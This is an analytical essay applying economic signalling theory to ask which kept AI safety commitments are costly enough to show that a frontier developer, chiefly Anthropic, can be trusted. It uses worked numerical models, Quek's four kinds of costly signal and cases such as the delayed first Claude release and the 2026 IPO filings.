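# Which kept AI safety commitments are costly enough to show that a developer can be trusted

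## How keeping a promise can show what kind of developer made it

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, make public promises about safety, many of which no law requires them to make. They promise, for example, to test new models for dangerous capabilities, publish what they find, and let outsiders check the work. A developer that keeps such a promise tends to cite its record as a reason to trust it with its next, more capable model. But keeping a promise is evidence of good faith only if a company that wanted merely to look as if it cared about safety would have been less likely to keep it. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s under the name of signalling theory, and their tools apply to AI developers with few changes.

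### What developers promise, and who reads the record

Many of the promises are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective July 8, 2026 has sections on risk reports, outside review of those reports and a roadmap for safety work, with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Developers have also made promises to governments, such as the voluntary commitments that the White House sought from them. Anthropic notes on a public page about how it meets its voluntary commitments that the various frameworks overlap considerably, so a long list of kept promises may include fewer separate promises than it seems to.

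Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applies signalling theory to AI developers and names workers, competitors, consumers and regulators as people who interpret what a developer does. Customers can reward a developer by buying its products, regulators by being lenient, and good researchers by working there. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, argues that rivals need credible evidence as much as governments do, because a company that cannot tell whether its competitors are taking precautions will neglect its own to keep up. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a related result from Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, who model companies racing to build very capable AI. In their model,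 if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off.

A reputation for safety can help a developer recruit staff. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for that reason, according to the website The State of AI, but then resigned, accusing both Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Anthropic defended itself by pointing to its testing for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, as City AM reported in *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

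Anthropic gained investors as readers in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus (Form S-1). A company files this document with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and is legally liable for false statements in it. The risk section runs to almost 70,000 words, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among those risks. By telling shareholders they could lose money if people think less of him, Anthropic is treating a good reputation as worth money.

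Looking committed to safety may not help a developer with everyone. As Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, Anthropic also told investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) closely read the parts of the prospectus he thought relevant and concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic judged that investors would not reward it for looking willing to make them.

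### Two kinds of developer

Suppose there are two kinds of developer. A committed developer values the safety result itself and would give something up for it even if nobody were watching. An opportunistic developer keeps a commitment only when it gains overall from doing so, counting the value of being trusted. Outsiders can't see which kind a company is, and its own staff may not be sure. Outsiders can only watch what the company does and adjust their opinion.

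How far an observer should adjust their belief that a developer is committed depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed act is from a committed developer than from an opportunistic one. An observer who starts at even odds and sees an act that committed developers perform twice as often as opportunists should move to odds of two to one, or a probability of about 0.67. If both kinds of developer perform the act equally often, the ratio is one and the observer's belief should not change, even if the act is admirable.

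Making a promise tells an observer little, because developers that are committed to safety and developers that are not both want to seem committed, and both can publish a policy. Sobel (2007) notes in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, that when every type of speaker wants the same response from the listener and talking costs nothing, the listener learns nothing from the talk. Rosenstock draws the same conclusion about AI companies, arguing that a statement of commitment cannot signal ethical intent on its own because such statements would first have to go together reliably with ethical behaviour. An observer can therefore learn only from what a developer does when the promise falls due and keeping it costs something.

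*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account of how cost can carry information. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see how much education the applicant has. In Spence's example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y, in money and effort, and a more productive worker only y/2.

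Suppose employers believe that workers with at least 1.5 units of education are worth 2 and all others are worth 1, and pay them accordingly. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without it. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. So only the more productive workers get the education, and the employers' belief is correct. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. The same thing happens with any education requirement between 1 and 2.

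Education stops distinguishing the two kinds of worker if employers require too little of it. If half the workers are of each kind, and employers pay the average value of 1.5 to those with 0.4 units of education and 1 to those without, everyone studies. Even a less productive worker gets 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 after the cost of studying, which is more than 1. This is called pooling. Both kinds act alike, so an observer cannot tell them apart. Spence writes that education at this level "conveys no useful information", yet each worker is still better off getting it.

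Spence's critical assumption is that the signal costs less for those who have the hidden quality. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice. He also notes that a person getting an education "need not think of himself as signaling". Similarly, a developer may keep a promise without thinking about its image, and observers can still learn from it if a less trustworthy developer would not have kept it.

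### The model

A developer's promise fits the same pattern. Keeping the promise costs c, but it also brings a side benefit b, which the developer gains even if nobody's trust changes. For example, a company that shelves a model can use the model's computing power for other work. The net cost is c − b. If observers become certain that the developer is committed, it gains a reputational reward worth R, in sales, recruits, share price or lighter regulation. Partial belief earns a proportional share, so a belief of 0.5 is worth half of R. A committed developer also values the safety result at v, which is more than zero, while an opportunist places no value on it. Before the promise falls due, the observer thinks the developer is committed with probability p.

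Keeping the promise costs both kinds of developer the same amount, c, but the committed developer gets back a benefit, v, that the opportunist does not. Its net cost is therefore lower, which provides the difference in cost that Spence requires.

Assume for now that observers treat any breach as proof of opportunism, so a developer that breaks its promise earns no reputational reward. The opportunist then keeps the promise only if the reward for keeping it, R times observers' resulting belief that the developer is committed, at least covers the net cost. The committed developer also gains v from keeping the promise, so it keeps it whenever the opportunist would.

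If both kinds of developer keep a low-cost promise, the observer learns nothing about which kind made it. The observer's belief stays at p, and the opportunist receives pR. This covers the opportunist's net cost of keeping the promise as long as c ≤ b + pR, so in this range the two kinds pool, meaning that both keep the promise.

If instead c > b + R, the opportunist breaks the promise, because even complete trust would not make keeping it worthwhile. The committed developer still keeps it as long as c ≤ b + R + v. In this range, only the committed developer keeps the promise, so observers who see it kept assign probability 1 to the developer being committed.

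When b + pR < c < b + R, neither pattern is stable. If opportunists always kept the promise, belief would stay at p, and pR would not cover the net cost, c − b, so they would stop. If they never kept it, a kept promise would prove commitment and earn all of R, which is more than the net cost, so they would start again. The stable outcome is partial separation, in which the opportunist keeps the promise only some of the time, at the rate that makes keeping it and breaking it equally attractive. At that rate, R times the belief equals the net cost, so the belief after a kept promise is (c − b)/R. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) contains the same logic in a different setting. When fewer imitators send a signal, observers think better of those who send it, which makes imitation worthwhile for the few who remain. No developer has to choose at random, because the rate can also be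 the share of opportunistic developers that keep the promise.

Bayes' rule implies that the opportunist keeps the promise with probability p(1 − m) / ((1 − p)m), where m is the belief (c − b)/R.

Suppose the observer starts at p = 0.5, full trust is worth R = $1,000m, and the side benefit is b = $200m. Pooling then lasts up to a cost of $700m, and full separation begins above $1,200m. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what real commitments cost.

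| Cost of keeping | Who keeps the promise | Likelihood ratio of keeping | Belief after keeping | Belief after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | Both kinds | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $600m | Both kinds | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $900m | Committed always, opportunist about 43% of the time | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| $1,300m | Committed only, if v is at least $100m | No upper limit | 1 | 0 |

In the $600m row, the kept promise should not change the observer's view of the developer, because the opportunist would have spent the money too. To be evidence of trustworthiness, the cost has to be large compared with the side benefit and the value of being trusted.

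A kept promise is therefore better evidence when the reward for keeping it is smaller. If R falls from $1,000m to $400m, perhaps because an important audience dislikes companies that fuss about safety, the cost above which imitation is unprofitable falls from $1,200m to $600m. Keeping the $900m promise then raises belief to 1 instead of 0.7, provided that the committed developer values the result at $300m or more.

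In the middle range, the observer's starting opinion p does not affect their final opinion, because the formula (c − b)/R does not contain it. An observer who began at 0.3 would also end at 0.7 after seeing the $900m promise kept. Opportunists who face a more suspicious public keep such promises less often (about 18% of the time here), so keeping one is stronger evidence that a developer is not an opportunist. An observer who began at 0.8 would stay at 0.8, because when the public is that trusting, opportunists gain enough from keeping the promise that they always do so. The kinds of developer then pool, meaning that they act alike and the observer cannot tell them apart.

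Full separation is harder to achieve than the table suggests, because the cost must fall between b + R and b + R + v. The width of that range is v, the value that the committed developer puts on the result. If v is $100m, the cost must be between $1,200m and $1,300m. At $1,500m the committed developer also breaks the promise, so a breach is no longer evidence of which kind of developer made it.

### Why a breach counts for more

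The derivation assumed that observers blame a breach on opportunism. This follows from Bayes' rule when opportunists break the promise and committed developers keep it. In the pooling range, however, both kinds keep the promise, so a breach has probability zero and Bayes' rule is undefined. Wolitzky (2024) explains in the lecture notes *Signaling Games* that signalling models so often have many equilibria because observers can hold almost any belief about an act that nobody performs, and different beliefs support different behaviour.

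Game theorists have narrowed the choice by asking who would have had a reason to perform the unexpected act. In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the best-known rule, the intuitive criterion, in 1987. Under it, observers rule out any type that could not gain from the act even if the act led them to the most favourable conclusion about that type. An opportunist that keeps the promise costing $600m nets $100m, which is half of R less the net cost of $400m. A committed developer that keeps it nets $100m plus v. If a breach earned complete trust, either type would net $1,000m by breaking the promise. The criterion therefore rules out the committed developer as the breaker only if v exceeds $900m. For a smaller v, it rules out neither type.

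Under a stricter condition, known as D1, observers must blame a breach entirely on the opportunist. D1 compares how favourable the reaction to a breach would have to be for each kind of developer to gain from it. The opportunist gains from breaking the $600m promise if observers would still believe, with a probability above 0.1, that it is committed. With v at $100m, the committed developer gains only if that probability is above 0.2. Any reaction that would tempt the committed developer therefore tempts the opportunist more strongly, and the same holds for every v above zero. Banks and Sobel (1987) proposed a weaker rule, divinity, under which suspicion of the likelier culprit may rise or stay the same but may not fall. Under that rule a breach can never improve a developer's standing, though it need not destroy it.

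Wolitzky reports an objection to these rules known as the Stiglitz critique. Cho and Kreps motivated their criterion by imagining a short speech in which the deviating player explains how others should interpret the deviation. The objection is that if players can make such speeches, the model should include them. This has some force here, since a developer that drops a promise usually publishes its reasons.

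The rules also allow a worse outcome, in which everyone expects a certain kind of promise to be broken. A developer that breaks one then loses no trust, so even a committed developer may not find it worthwhile to keep its word. If keeping the promise costs $900m and v is $150m, a developer that alone kept its word would gain $500m in reputation and $150m from the result itself, which is less than its net cost of $700m. So it too breaks the promise, and belief stays at 0.5. The three ranges assume that people expect developers to keep their promises, and the results depend partly on that expectation.

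Where it holds, keeping a promise and breaking it change belief by very different amounts. At $100m, a kept promise leaves belief at 0.5 and a broken one lowers it to zero. This follows from a general rule that an observer's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by probability. At $900m, there is a 71% chance that the promise is kept and belief rises to 0.7, and a 29% chance that it is broken and belief falls to zero, which averages 0.5. When everybody expects a promise to be kept, keeping it can barely raise belief, but a rare breach can lower it a lot.

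Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, derive this asymmetry from a model in which people differ by degrees in how much they care about others, rather than falling into two kinds. Those who care enough perform a costly good deed. Honour is the average character of those who do it, and stigma is the average character of those who do not. Suppose that concern for safety is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among developers, with an average of 0.5. If the top nine-tenths keep a promise, their average is 0.55 and that of the rest is 0.05, so keeping it gains a developer 0.05 in esteem and breaking it loses 0.45. If only the top tenth keep it, keeping it gains 0.45 and breaking it loses 0.05. Bénabou and Tirole call behaviour of the first kind, which "everyone but the worst people do", respectable, and behaviour of the second kind admirable.

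Stigma of this kind depends on breaches staying rare. Bénabou and Tirole cite some evidence for this from work by Timothy Besley, Anders Jensen and Torsten Persson on local taxes in England and Wales, where 97% of people at first complied. Evasion rose to about 15% under an unpopular poll tax, in force from 1990 to 1993, and was still above its old level in 2009, long after the old kind of tax had returned. Evading had become something that ordinary people did. If several developers drop the same promise, the next would probably face less stigma for dropping it.

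### What the model leaves out

There are more than two kinds of real developer. If there is a lukewarm developer that values the result at $50m, as well as the opportunist and a devoted developer that values it at $500m, both the lukewarm and the devoted one will keep a promise that costs $1,250m. An observer who sees the promise kept can rule out the opportunist but can't tell which of the other two made it. A kept promise therefore shows only that a developer cares at least a certain amount. The theory also gets weaker with more types. Wolitzky notes that the intuitive criterion singles out one separating outcome in Spence's model when there are two types, but that the argument fails with three.

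A developer's kind can also change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how a state could credibly promise not to abuse very powerful AI, and give the name "type shift" to the problem that a government's intentions may alter when its personnel do, or when the people in charge change their minds. Companies replace executives and take on shareholders, so a promise kept in 2024 is evidence about the developer of 2024. (Patell and Guest pair this with a "power shift", in which the later stakes dwarf anything a promise costs today.)

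In the model, nobody breaks a promise by accident, but in practice people miss deadlines and tests go wrong. Suppose that both kinds of developer always mean to keep a promise that is easy to keep, but that a committed developer slips 2% of the time and an opportunist, which spends less on getting it right, slips 10% of the time. A kept promise then raises the probability that the developer is committed from 0.5 to 0.52, while a breach lowers it to 0.17. A breach is still the stronger evidence, and this follows from Bayes' rule without any special assumption about unexpected acts. If both kinds slipped equally often, a breach would be no evidence at all, so how damning a missed commitment is depends on whether a careful company would have missed it less often.

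The model also assumes that somebody checks whether promises are kept. If checking takes effort and everyone is sure that a promise was kept, nobody will check, and then the opportunist has no reason to keep it. Wolitzky presents work by Tommaso Denti which shows that the outcome in that case cannot be pure pooling. The opportunist must break the promise just often enough to make checking worthwhile, and does so less often as checking gets easier. Some quiet breaches are therefore likely when a promise demands little of a developer and few outsiders verify it.

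The model takes promises as given, but developers write their own. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a borrower who offers lenders an interest rate and later repays or defaults, when the lenders cannot see how much the borrower stands to lose by defaulting. Li shows that in a single transaction, under the intuitive criterion, every borrower offers only what the least reliable would honour. Reliable and unreliable borrowers cannot all make a higher offer and differ only in whether they repay, because a borrower who means to repay would prefer a slightly less generous offer that lenders will believe, while one who means to default does not care what rate it promises. By analogy, developers would promise only what an opportunist would also deliver, and all would keep their promises, so observers would learn nothing about which developers to trust. Li acknowledges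 that earlier work on repeated relationships reaches the opposite conclusion, and AI developers do face the same regulators, staff and customers year after year.

Critics already make this complaint in plainer terms. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* says that the only binding commitment in the company's September 2023 scaling policy was to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, and that in February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with published goals on which it grades itself. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company no longer thought unilateral commitments made sense if competitors pressed ahead. In the model, a developer can only keep a promise or break it, and cannot openly rewrite it before it falls due. An opportunist would rewrite a promise if the burden of keeping it had outgrown the reward.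 A committed developer would do the same if the burden had also outgrown what it was willing to sacrifice for the result.

Finally, the observer in the model knows the promise's cost c and side benefit b, but real observers mostly do not. A developer has an incentive to overstate what a promise cost and keep quiet about what it gained. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes a similar case, in which one AI company shares evidence of danger with another. The rival suspects exaggeration, and the evidence is most credible when the rival is close to verifying it for itself. Observers can be badly wrong about the net cost. Suppose the $900m promise actually had a side benefit of $700m, where observers had assumed $200m. The net cost is then $200m, both kinds of developer would have paid it, and belief should be 0.5. Observers who took the company's figures at face value would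 put it at 0.7.

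## Which costs deter an imitator and which do not

The signalling model treats the cost of a promise as a single quantity, c, which the developer incurs when the promise falls due. In practice, developers incur costs at different times and under different conditions, so two equally costly signals can differ greatly in how well they deter an opportunist. Scholars of international relations have studied these differences in signals sent by governments, which often have to convince rivals who suspect a bluff.

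### Four ways to pay

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a threat credible. It can sink costs, by spending money or effort it will not recover whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands, by arranging to suffer if it backs down, as a leader does by making a threat in front of voters who punish empty threats.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two kinds of cost differ both in when they fall and in whether they depend on a breach. The sender bears a sunk cost up front whatever it does later, but bears a tied-hands cost later and only if it breaks its commitment. Quek adds the other two combinations. Instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a military base abroad. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender recovers some or all of them by keeping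 its commitment. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, recovers part of their cost only if it goes to war and uses them.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The examples in the table are theirs.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | If it keeps its word | If it breaks its word | Example in AI |
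|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Pays nothing | Pays | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Up front | Pays | Pays | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later, often repeatedly | Pays | Pays | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible | Up front | Recovers some or all | Loses it | Investment in more interpretable models |

Tying a developer's hands with a penalty for breaking a promise changes what an opportunist does after promising. Suppose a $500m penalty is added to the promise that costs $900m to keep, with a side benefit of $200m and a reward of $1,000m for full trust. An opportunist that has made the promise will now keep it, so observers learn nothing new when it does. They learn from the developer's earlier decision to sign up to the penalty, provided that it was free to refuse and that refusing earns no trust. Signing commits an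 opportunist to a net cost of $700m, which is worthwhile only if observers' belief in those who sign is at least 0.7. Without the penalty, observers reached the same belief only when the promise was kept, whereas now they reach it on the day of signing.

The penalty for breaking a promise must still deter a developer after it has collected most of the value of being trusted. A developer might, for instance, sell shares while its reputation is high and then break the promise, losing only the penalty and whatever its reputation is still worth.

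A sunk cost gives a developer no reason to keep its word later, because the money is gone either way. It can only deter an opportunist from imitating a committed developer in the first place, and to do that it must exceed everything the opportunist hopes to gain from being trusted, including what it can make by betraying that trust later. Suppose trust is worth $1,000m to any developer and an opportunist can make a further $300m by breaking its word. If each spends $1,100m to win trust and gets nothing else for the money, the committed developer loses $100m and the opportunist gains $200m. Sunk costs work better when they buy something that only a committed developer wants, such as safety research with no commercial use, because the committed developer then gets some value from the spending itself and the opportunist does not.

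Instalments are a weaker signal than their total suggests, because an opportunist can plan to stop paying. At an interest rate of 10%, a pledge of $100m a year for ten years is worth $614m today, but an opportunist that plans to stop after two years expects to pay only $174m in present value. Quek distinguishes instalments that the sender cannot escape from those it can, and notes that the second kind may need to be backed by tied hands. Each payment does, however, give the observer fresh evidence about whoever now runs the company.

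Reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered later, so if recovery depends on keeping a promise, an opportunist again has something to lose by breaking it. A developer that puts $500m in escrow, to be returned if it keeps its promise, has the same incentive to keep it as under a $500m penalty, and nobody has to collect the money afterwards. A developer that intends to keep its promise gives up only the use of the money while it is in escrow, which at 10% is about $50m a year.

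### What observers make of each kind

Quek tested how people judge the four kinds of cost in experiments on 1,707 American adults, recruited online in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. The text then described one kind of cost attached to the threat and gave its size as 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

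| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A low cost made a threat more believable only when the sender could recover it. For the other three kinds of cost, average belief dipped between cost levels 0 and 2, though by amounts that chance could explain. Fearon had suggested that such a dip might occur because a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender was unwilling to pay for a full one. High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs raised belief, but high instalment costs did not reliably raise it above the costless level, which fits the idea that people discount future payments.

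The comparison between kinds of cost is less reliable than the comparison between sizes. When the cost was 0, all four versions described an empty threat, yet the ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. The wording alone therefore shifted ratings by as much as 1.34 points, almost three times the effect of raising a tied-hands cost from 0 to 10. The participants were also judging threats between imaginary countries and had nothing at stake.

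They were also reporting what they found believable, which may differ from what a signal reveals. In an earlier experiment by Quek, some players in a game were randomly given stronger reasons to fight. Those players were more likely to sink costs, so the signal did carry information, but their opponents backed down just as often when no costs had been sunk. An AI developer could likewise make a sacrifice that ought to persuade people but persuades nobody, or win trust with a gesture that any rival could have made.

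### When the stakes grow after the promise

Patell and Guest considered the same four kinds of cost when they asked how the United States could promise not to use very powerful AI to crush its adversaries. They conclude that sunk and instalment costs would be poor signals of restraint. Both a restrained government and an aggressive one would want to avoid a preventive attack while building the technology, but the aggressive one has more to gain from avoiding it because it expects to dominate everyone afterwards. It would therefore accept any sunk or instalment cost that a restrained government would accept.

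Tying hands at least creates a penalty for betrayal, but the penalty has to exceed what the betrayal would gain, and somebody has to be able to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments might want to punish the breach but no longer be able to. Reducible costs avoid this problem because the government has already handed over the money. Patell and Guest rate them among the more promising options, but worry that the deposit would have to be enormous and that governments have hardly any experience with such arrangements.

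They also consider removing the option to cheat altogether, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with an attack. Adversaries would then need to confirm that the known systems refuse and that no unknown ones exist, and both are hard to check. This analysis assumes the most demanding case, in which everyone is sure that the technology will bring overwhelming power. If adversaries doubt that, less reassurance may be enough.

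Companies face smaller temptations than a state on the verge of dominating the world, but part of the argument still applies to them. Shareholders, like voters, may forgive a broken promise that benefits them. Customers can punish a developer only if they can switch to a competitor, so a developer with a long lead would have less to fear from its customers. And if a developer expects that breaking a promise will be most valuable later, the promises it kept while the stakes were small are weak evidence of what it will do then.

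### The delay of the first Claude

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner used Anthropic's handling of its first Claude model as an example of a costly signal. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, the company trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude after the gap between its model and publicly available ones had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, in November 2022.

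The CSET brief argued that by waiting to release its product until another company had a comparable one on the market, Anthropic accepted possible losses of future revenue and showed that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to set off. The brief classed those losses as instalment costs. Toner, one of its three authors, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor.

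The delay fits Quek's instalment label only loosely, because a sender bears instalment costs whatever it does later, while Anthropic could have ended its losses on any day by releasing the model. Anthropic had not publicly promised to wait, so the delay is evidence about its priorities rather than about whether it keeps its word. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* itself cautions that not all signals are intentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

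Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in mid-2022 should be judged by what the company expected to lose at the time. Nobody then knew how large the audience for a chatbot would be, and the loss looks large in hindsight because ChatGPT later made OpenAI a household name. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview. Google announced its conversational model LaMDA in 2021 and did not turn it into a widely available chatbot until 2023. A company with no special concern for safety could therefore have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as the risk of embarrassing mistakes or doubts about whether anyone would pay.

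Anthropic's loss was offset by its use of the model for research, its entry into a market that ChatGPT had already shown to exist, and a story about restraint that researchers at a respected university later repeated. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay, *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, recalled that a limited deployment began about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested $300m. If that is right, Anthropic released Claude when it needed new money. But ChatGPT had also recently removed Anthropic's stated reason for waiting, so we cannot tell from the dates which consideration mattered more.

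In 2022, outsiders could see very little of Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views* that its motto had been "show, don't tell" and that it was only then explaining its strategy. A delay that a company expected to stay hidden would be good evidence of its motives, because an opportunist gains nothing from a sacrifice that nobody notices. But the public learned about this delay from Anthropic, in the month that Claude went on general release, and could not check whether the model had been fit to sell the previous summer. If there was a 50% chance that an opportunist in the same position would have waited for commercial reasons, the likelihood ratio is only 2. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner were right to count the delay in Anthropic's favour, but it supports a modest change of opinion at most.

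### What a few hundred million dollars can show

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4bn in the third quarter of 2025 to $17bn in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan 2026), which draws on the amended prospectus. A $500m penalty would have equalled 36% of revenue in the earlier quarter and 3% in the later one. This is a mild version of the power shift, the problem of growing stakes that Patell and Guest describe.

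A developer's market value gives a sense of what trust might be worth to it. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). If a developer is worth $1 trillion and being believed committed to safety adds 1% to its value, the reputational reward R is $10bn. Suppose also that observers initially think the developer is equally likely to be committed or opportunistic, and that the promise has no side benefit. Both kinds of developer will then keep any promise that costs up to $5bn. The opportunist will sometimes keep a promise that costs between $5bn and $10bn, but never one that costs more.

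A sacrifice of $300m is far below both figures. An opportunist would make it as a routine investment in its image, so it should not change observers' minds. It would fully separate the two kinds only if R were below $300m, or 0.03% of the company's value, and it would be evidence at all only if R were below $600m, or 0.06%.

A reward of that size would be too small for investors or the company to detect in the share price, so they could not tell from it whether a safety measure had paid for itself. Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By the end of the week it was worth $1.6 trillion (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, 2026). That drop of $150bn is 500 times the sacrifice in the example.

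EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest target for a private valuation is $1.25 trillion. By the same arithmetic, 1% of that is $12.5 billion.

### Does a safety reputation sell?

The 1% figure is an assumption. Nobody has measured the true figure, but there are reasons to think it is above zero. Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. An Anthropic information sheet similarly tells customers that the company's safety research helps to keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises". Anthropic also mentions safety to investors, on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The cover describes the company's legal form, which obliges it to weigh public benefit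 alongside profit, as consistent with its commitment to safety.

Some of Anthropic's critics agree that a reputation for safety attracts customers, and they think worse of the company for it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, said Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). She also argued that the company had focused on distant catastrophes and neglected present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

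Khlaaf's second point concerns what customers are paying for. A bank that buys an AI system wants it to follow instructions and keep data private. If safety research makes the product better at these things, the extra sales are a side benefit, b. If the bank buys because it trusts the company, the sales count toward the reputational reward, R. In either case, the sales offset some of an opportunist's spending on safety, so that spending is weaker evidence that a developer can be trusted. Safety measures that customers never notice, such as precautions against a model misbehaving inside the developer's own offices, are better evidence in this respect.

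Recent results suggest that the advantage has limits. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing by 144% in the second. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals' in practical use, and mentions that users disliked several of them. If customers leave when a competitor's model works better, a reputation for safety is at most one of their reasons for buying. R could still be many times $300m, since even a 1% difference in revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $680m a year.

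### Why rich companies can imitate more easily

A given sum is weaker evidence when it comes from a rich developer, because the reward for being trusted tends to grow with the company. If that reward is 1% of market value, it is $10bn for a developer worth $1 trillion and $50m for one worth $5bn. The smaller company could not justify a $300m sacrifice as an investment in its image, so if it makes one, it probably wants the result for its own sake.

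The other reason is that a dollar is worth more to a company that is short of money. At the end of September 2026 Anthropic had $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and $300m is 0.2% of that. A start-up with $400m in the bank would risk its existence by giving up $300m. Suppose each dollar is worth three to the start-up, so that paying $300m is equivalent to losing $900m. If trust is worth $400m to every developer and a committed one also values the result at $200m, a committed start-up will not pay, because the $900m loss exceeds its $600m benefit. A rich opportunist will pay $300m to gain trust worth $400m. Observers who took the payment as a sign of commitment would then identify the wrong developer as committed. Spence's mechanism needs the signal to be cheaper for those who have the hidden quality, but this signal is cheaper for richer developers, whether or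 not they are committed.

Anthropic is less free to spend its cash than the total implies. Nolan reports that it has committed to spending about $895.4bn, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and that it made an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter. But $2bn of that quarter's expenses were non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations, so the company could easily devote a few hundred million dollars to purposes other than profit.

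Some sacrifices grow with the company and so keep their value as evidence. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $1.3bn a week. A year earlier, giving up a week's sales would have cost it roughly $100m, but the burden relative to its size would have been the same. A promise to forgo a share of revenue, or to wait a set time before selling something, is therefore harder to outgrow than a promise to spend a fixed amount.

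### Five questions for every case

Developers have made very different kinds of sacrifices, and outsiders seldom know enough to quantify c, b and R. Five questions cover most of what the theory requires.

1. Was the act voluntary? An opportunist would also obey a law or a court order, so compliance has a likelihood ratio close to one. If the developer chose to bind itself earlier, the evidence lies in that choice.

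2. What was the net cost? The relevant figure is what the developer expected to lose when it decided, less any side benefits. It needs comparing with what trust is worth to a company of that size, because almost any sum sounds large to an individual.

3. Who could verify it? A developer can describe an ordinary delay as restraint if nobody outside knows why it happened. Evidence from the customers it turned away, from an assessor with access to its systems or from a document that carries legal liability is worth more than the company's own account.

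4. Can the developer undo it? A company that can reverse a decision next month has paid only for the time so far. The evidence builds up as long as the decision stands, whereas giving something up for good puts the whole cost on the table at once.

5. What did rivals do in the same position? Nobody can observe what an opportunist would have done in a developer's place, and the conduct of its competitors is the nearest substitute. If four out of five opportunists would have acted in the same way, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1.25. In September 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, OpenAI announced that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. When competitors with different reputations take similar precautions,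 the likeliest explanation is that the circumstances made caution worthwhile for anyone. They might also all be committed, which is why a rival that faced the same choice and decided the other way is so informative.

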